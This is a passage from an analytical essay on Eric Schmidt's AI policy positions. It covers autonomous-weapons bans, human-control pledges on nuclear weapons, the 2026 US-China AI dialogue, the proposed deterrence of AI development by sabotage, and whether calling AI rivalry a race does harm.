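Lack of trust is another obstacle. Jeffrey Ding, who rejected the commission's forecast about China, has studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Hatz reports that he found sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. She also describes research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American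 dominance. Schmidt could face the same objection, because he wants China to accept reciprocal limits on AI while the United States stays two generations ahead in chips.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Schmidt's openness to arms control in *Daedalus* contrasts with the commission's flat rejection of a global ban on autonomous weapons a year earlier. The commissioners gave several reasons:

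- A well-tested autonomous weapon can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorizes its use.
- Existing Pentagon procedures are good enough to ensure that American weapons are safe and lawful.
- There is little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
- A ban would deny these weapons to the United States and its allies, while promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones".

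The third and fourth reasons suggest that no reciprocal limit would work. If Russia and China will break their promises, asking them for a pledge on nuclear weapons is pointless too, yet the commissioners recommended asking for one and admitted they could not verify it.

The commissioners argued that the pledge could stabilize relations anyway. They called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but their description is closer to an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, whereas in an assurance game each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so reassurance can be enough. Few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they would give up little by pledging not to. A secret stock of autonomous drones could win a battle, so the temptation to break a ban on them would be much greater. On this reading,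 the commissioners' positions on the pledge and the ban are consistent. They conceded, though, that a pledge would do little about a leadership that trusted machines more than its own officers.

Klare says a draft of the report "exudes a distinct Cold War character" because it treats AI as the factor that will decide future wars. He contrasts the commission's confidence in autonomous weapons with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. He also credits the commission with adopting the experts' recommendations on escalation "in one form or another".

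The critics are right to question the commission's faith in procedures. Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons are department policy, so a later defense secretary can change them, and they do nothing to reassure a rival who cannot see how the department applies them. But the critics have not solved the verification problem either. Schmidt avoids this dispute in the essay. He never says whether his "AI arms control" could include a ban, and the commission supported all the measures he describes.

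### Human control of nuclear weapons

One of those measures has been a diplomatic success. Schmidt wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and then seek similar commitments from other states. The commission had asked for the statement to appear in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and it did in October 2022, two months after the United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

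*"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that by July 2026 all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, along with India and Pakistan, had made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons use. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

| Country | Recent position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reaffirmed in May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
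| China | 2024 statement with Biden and 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons, with humans taking "ultimate responsibility" |
| Russia | 2026 treaty report | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the nuclear field |
| Britain | 2022 defense AI strategy and joint paper | Political control of nuclear weapons "at all times" |
| France | 2022 joint paper, noted again in 2026 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
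| India | February 2026 statement | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Response to a UN resolution | Support for human control over decisions on use |

The American promise covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A leader could keep the narrower promise and still order a launch because an AI system had misread a radar signal.

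Shanahan considers such indirect influence the harder problem. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he was almost certain that states would use it in related systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence analysis. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they were seeing. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning, where it could catch false alarms. That may well be right, but the safeguard of keeping a human in the loop then depends on the quality of the information that person gets.

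There is also no way to enforce the promises. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice. Russia has objected to writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, saying that international law does not define them.

### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

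China had resisted a formal strategic dialogue for nearly a decade when the commission wrote its report. The United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

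Schmidt had hoped that early talks would at least produce a common vocabulary. The White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is mostly branding, but it makes it less clear which systems the agreement covers.

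The incident channel is the most concrete result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the cyber example above, such a channel would probably be too slow to prevent the first exchange, but it could help officials avoid further exchanges.

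Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on basic AI safety measures, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

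According to Bessent's account, the new understanding is much broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it may also be weaker. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person switches the system on. If it means the second, both countries could keep almost every autonomous weapon they want.

The talks have done little to settle the wider technology rivalry. The United States kept chip export controls out of its September proposal for an alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute over those controls remained open after the November summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes,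 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The limits are only promises so far, but this is roughly the mix of technological competition and talks about the technology's dangers that Schmidt recommended in 2022.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt had by then proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hatz summarizes it as deterrence through mutual vulnerability to attacks on critical AI infrastructure.

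The argument is that if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals have reason to stop it, because it might use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They can begin with spying and covert sabotage of the training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. If every state expects this response, none should make the attempt. The other two parts of the strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and strengthening America's AI industry and chip supply.

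One objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's program, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think a state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that as a rival's AI advances, the threat becomes more credible but also more dangerous to carry out.

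It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a commercial product, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A state could therefore start a conflict over a commercial model, or wait so long that a dangerous one has been finished and copied to places it cannot reach.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction works because a state can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it doesn't need to strike first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival achieves AI dominance. Each side would also want to plant malware in the other's data centers ahead of time, which the other could easily mistake for the start of an attack.

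The 2022 essay lists fast cyberattacks and preemption among the main threats to stability, but by 2025 Schmidt was counting on the threat of sabotage to preserve it. This approach avoids formal verification, but only by relying on spies to detect what inspectors cannot. The 2022 essay also treats American leadership as the goal, while *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a secretive, Manhattan Project-style American program to build superintelligence first, because China would have good reason to sabotage it.

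## Whether AI rivalry is an arms race, and whether calling it one does harm

People use "AI race" for several kinds of rivalry. An arms race is a build-up of weapons in which each rival reacts to the other's gains. In a technology race, rivals hurry to develop or adopt something first, whether or not it is a weapon. In ordinary economic competition, companies compete for customers, and both countries can get richer. Race framing describes AI policy in any of these rivalries as a contest that one country wins and the other loses.

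Commercial and military rivalry overlap in practice. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that AI rivalry is mainly commercial because the leading companies are not building weapons and because revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. But some of those companies also work for the armed forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could avoid provoking its rivals, mentions recent Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

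Schmidt never uses the phrase "arms race", or even the word "race", in the *Daedalus* essay. He writes about competition, what the country must do "to stay ahead", and the mix of public and private effort "needed to win". He is mostly describing a technology race that includes a commercial contest. His military passages are about instability, and he doesn't propose matching China weapon for weapon. Still, "win" is a mild form of race framing. Most of the critics below attack race framing in general rather than his essay, though a few discuss his commission or his later work.

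### Is "arms race" the wrong label?

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. He says that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that armed forces spend too little on it for their competition to count as an arms race.

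For the spending test, Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, driven by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

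His conclusion is probably right, but that figure doesn't establish it, because Wallace's test is about growth and 0.7 percent is a share. The AI part of the budget has in fact grown quickly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article, the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 percent a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace was measuring total military spending, where an extra billion dollars hardly shows. (The $800 million and Scharre's $5 billion are only a year apart, which gives some idea of how little agreement there is on what counts as AI spending.)

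A test of total spending could also miss a race in one kind of weapon, such as autonomous drones. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI. She also defends the nuclear comparison against people who dismiss it because the technologies differ. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, and Schmidt uses the comparison this way when he explains why inspectors can count warheads but not AI systems.

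Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. That term describes Schmidt's military argument better than "arms race" does. It is not much more reassuring, because Scharre thinks a security dilemma could push armed forces to automate until humans lose control of the fighting, even if no state's military spending grows abnormally.

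### Does believing in a race make AI more dangerous?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, were among the first to distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. Scharre (2019), in *Foreign Affairs*, went further, arguing that the real danger for each country came from the perception of a race, rather than from falling behind, because that perception would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems".

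His best example of a dangerous rush is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, rather than an AI system. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that an armed force will skip tests when it is in a hurry, but the program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Talk of an arms race is only one source of haste, and AI companies would presumably still rush to beat one another if nobody mentioned China.

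Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to superintelligent AI. They see three dangers in a race: the other side might win, the race might start a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. A race encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public. It also leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the rivals to cooperate on it. Schmidt largely agrees with this objection. In support of it, Rendall and colleagues cite a passage he co-wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid lagging behind.

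The usual reply is that a lead allows more work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for that work at the critical moment. Research that Hatz reviews offers some support, finding that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking and that Washington would then choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that Washington would do so under President Trump.

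A related disagreement concerns timing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If that period is more dangerous, there is a case for getting through it quickly, but the case looks weak if nobody can control the systems that arrive at the end of it.

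### An illustration of how race talk could tip a decision

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers here are invented and show how much one state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, and the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the rival races. If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is below one third.

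Suppose a leader first puts the chance that the rival will race at 20 percent. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the leader holds back. After a year of speeches and headlines about a race, the leader's estimate rises to 50 percent, even though neither the technology nor the rival's intentions have changed. Holding back is then worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the leader races. The rival notices and does the same, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back. Rendall and colleagues fear something like this when they write that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

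The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and talk about the rival's intentions makes no difference. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world are in effect assuming payoffs like these. Calling AI rivalry a race can therefore do harm in two ways, by making the rival look more likely to race and by making victory look more valuable. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, makes victory look more valuable.

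If, on the other hand, a state that gets left behind can catch up quickly, showing restraint while the rival races might be worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice up to a 50 percent chance that the rival races. A state can also try to convince its rival that it is less likely to race by showing restraint itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* defends this as self-interest rather than a favor to adversaries, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging to the United States.

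Real governments have more than two options, and there is little direct evidence that race talk has changed their choices. One piece of evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But Trump and Xi reached their autumn 2026 understandings on AI safety while Trump was still talking about winning, so race talk evidently doesn't rule out cooperation, though it may make it harder.

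### Using China as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race and deal with the consequences afterwards. Abiri cites several examples. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on the most advanced models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that China would win without it.

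The argument does not always work. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In California, opponents of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned on their website that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though his veto message mainly criticized its focus on the largest models, and he signed a narrower AI safety law the next year.

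Abiri's case rests on whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, not on whether "race" is a fair description. His strongest point is that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so giving up safety rules gains very little. A supporter of deregulation could draw the opposite lesson, since a few months of paperwork could wipe out a lead of a few months. Which of them is right depends on how much a short lead is worth and whether the rules cause that much delay.

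On the second question, Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also benefited from generous subsidies, so the example doesn't prove much. China's record on AI is better evidence. When Beijing issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a plan for blanket licensing, which Abiri sees as a Chinese version of the same sacrifice, but it kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under those rules, so regulation that strict clearly doesn't prevent developers from competing.

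The race framing can also be used to argue for more regulation. Washington justified its chip export controls, which are among the heaviest restrictions on the industry, as necessary to stay ahead of China. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic supported the goal of American dominance and also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful AI systems rapidly. Sacks told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In the essay, Schmidt uses the rivalry to warn that antitrust action could hold back American platforms, but also to call for stronger data security laws and major cybersecurity reforms.

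### Who promoted the idea

Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues about how the technology industry helped spread the story of an AI race. One of its examples is Alexandr Wang, who ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Less than two months after the advertisement, he and Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*. In another, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

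The Transformer article describes the commission Schmidt chaired, which called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, as "stacked with industry insiders". "Stacked" is a little strong, since four of the 15 members worked for large technology companies, though those four and Schmidt had plenty at stake. The article also lists Schmidt and SCSP among the people and groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Schmidt's standing helped the commission get attention. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that the commission's report would not be ignored, partly "because of who wrote it".

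A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the story of a race for global dominance largely a fiction, spread by people who stand to benefit through investments and looser rules. Some of them, including Schmidt, do stand to benefit, but a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates have legitimate concerns. The interested parties also disagree about policy, which they presumably would not if they had invented the race to get one particular policy. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

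The critics also have connections to these organizations. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has funded two on that list, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The article discloses this, while the author note in *Daedalus* does not mention Schmidt's investments.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in September 2025, calls the claim that the United States and China are both racing to AGI "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". It argues that American companies are racing toward AGI, mostly against each other, while China concentrates on long-term development.

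Transformer lays out much of the evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

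Researchers at CSET dispute part of this. In a 2025 report on Wuhan, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and a colleague described the city's rollout of embodied AI, which learns from acting in the physical world, as an alternative route to AGI. If they are right, anyone who looks only for giant data centers and language models will miss much of the Chinese effort. Transformer itself reports that several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI has to be embodied, but takes this as a sign that China has no single AGI strategy. Company leaders are less cautious than officials, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

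The critics also disagree about how China sees AI. Transformer says Chinese policymakers treat AI like electricity rather than a decisive weapon. Abiri says party leaders present it as "a zero-sum contest for national survival", and cites Xi's 2018 instruction to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. He concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements because its internal debates are closed. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if China wants to lead in AI generally but has not made AGI its end goal. That seems the most likely reading of the public evidence, though a secret AGI program would look much the same from outside.

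This objection barely weakens the 2022 essay, in which Schmidt never mentions AGI. His statement that China aims for "global preeminence in AI by 2030" closely follows the Chinese government's 2017 plan. The objection matters more for *Superintelligence Strategy*, because a threat to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence deters little if the rival isn't making one.

### The cost of falling behind, and Schmidt's later position

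Scharre rejects the arms race label but makes the best historical argument for Schmidt's worry. A country can lose a great deal by adopting a general-purpose technology late, even without an arms race. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing, and China had about a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

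But the advantage built up over a century and went to countries that used the new machines throughout their economies. A few months' lead in steam engines would not have been enough. If AI follows the same pattern, wide adoption matters more than having the best model. A sudden leap to superintelligence would break the pattern, which is one reason people who expect one worry much more about coming second.

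Schmidt has moved toward the first view. In August 2025 he and the technology researcher Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on AGI. They warned that the United States could fall behind China, which was more interested in putting existing AI to use. They still described a race, but one that was more about applying AI than reaching AGI. The article seems at odds with the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published only five months earlier. The two can be consistent if superintelligence is unlikely soon but disastrous in the wrong hands, though the change of emphasis is large.

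In December 2025 Schmidt described the rivalry in *TIME* as several overlapping contests. That description is more useful than calling it a single race, because a country can lead in one contest and trail in another, and a policy that helps in one may hurt in another. For example, chip controls may protect the American lead in the most capable models while giving Chinese companies more reason to compete on cheap, open ones.

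Chinese state media have also reported Schmidt as saying that the rivalry is not zero-sum. Those remarks deserve less weight than the articles he signed, since Beijing's outlets have an obvious reason to publicize an American who says so. They would not be much of a reversal, however, because in 2022 he already wanted to keep joint research and trade alongside the effort to win. That position resembles the "practical, nuanced mix of competition and cooperation" that Pascal and Hwang (2019) recommended in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* as the alternative to an arms race approach.
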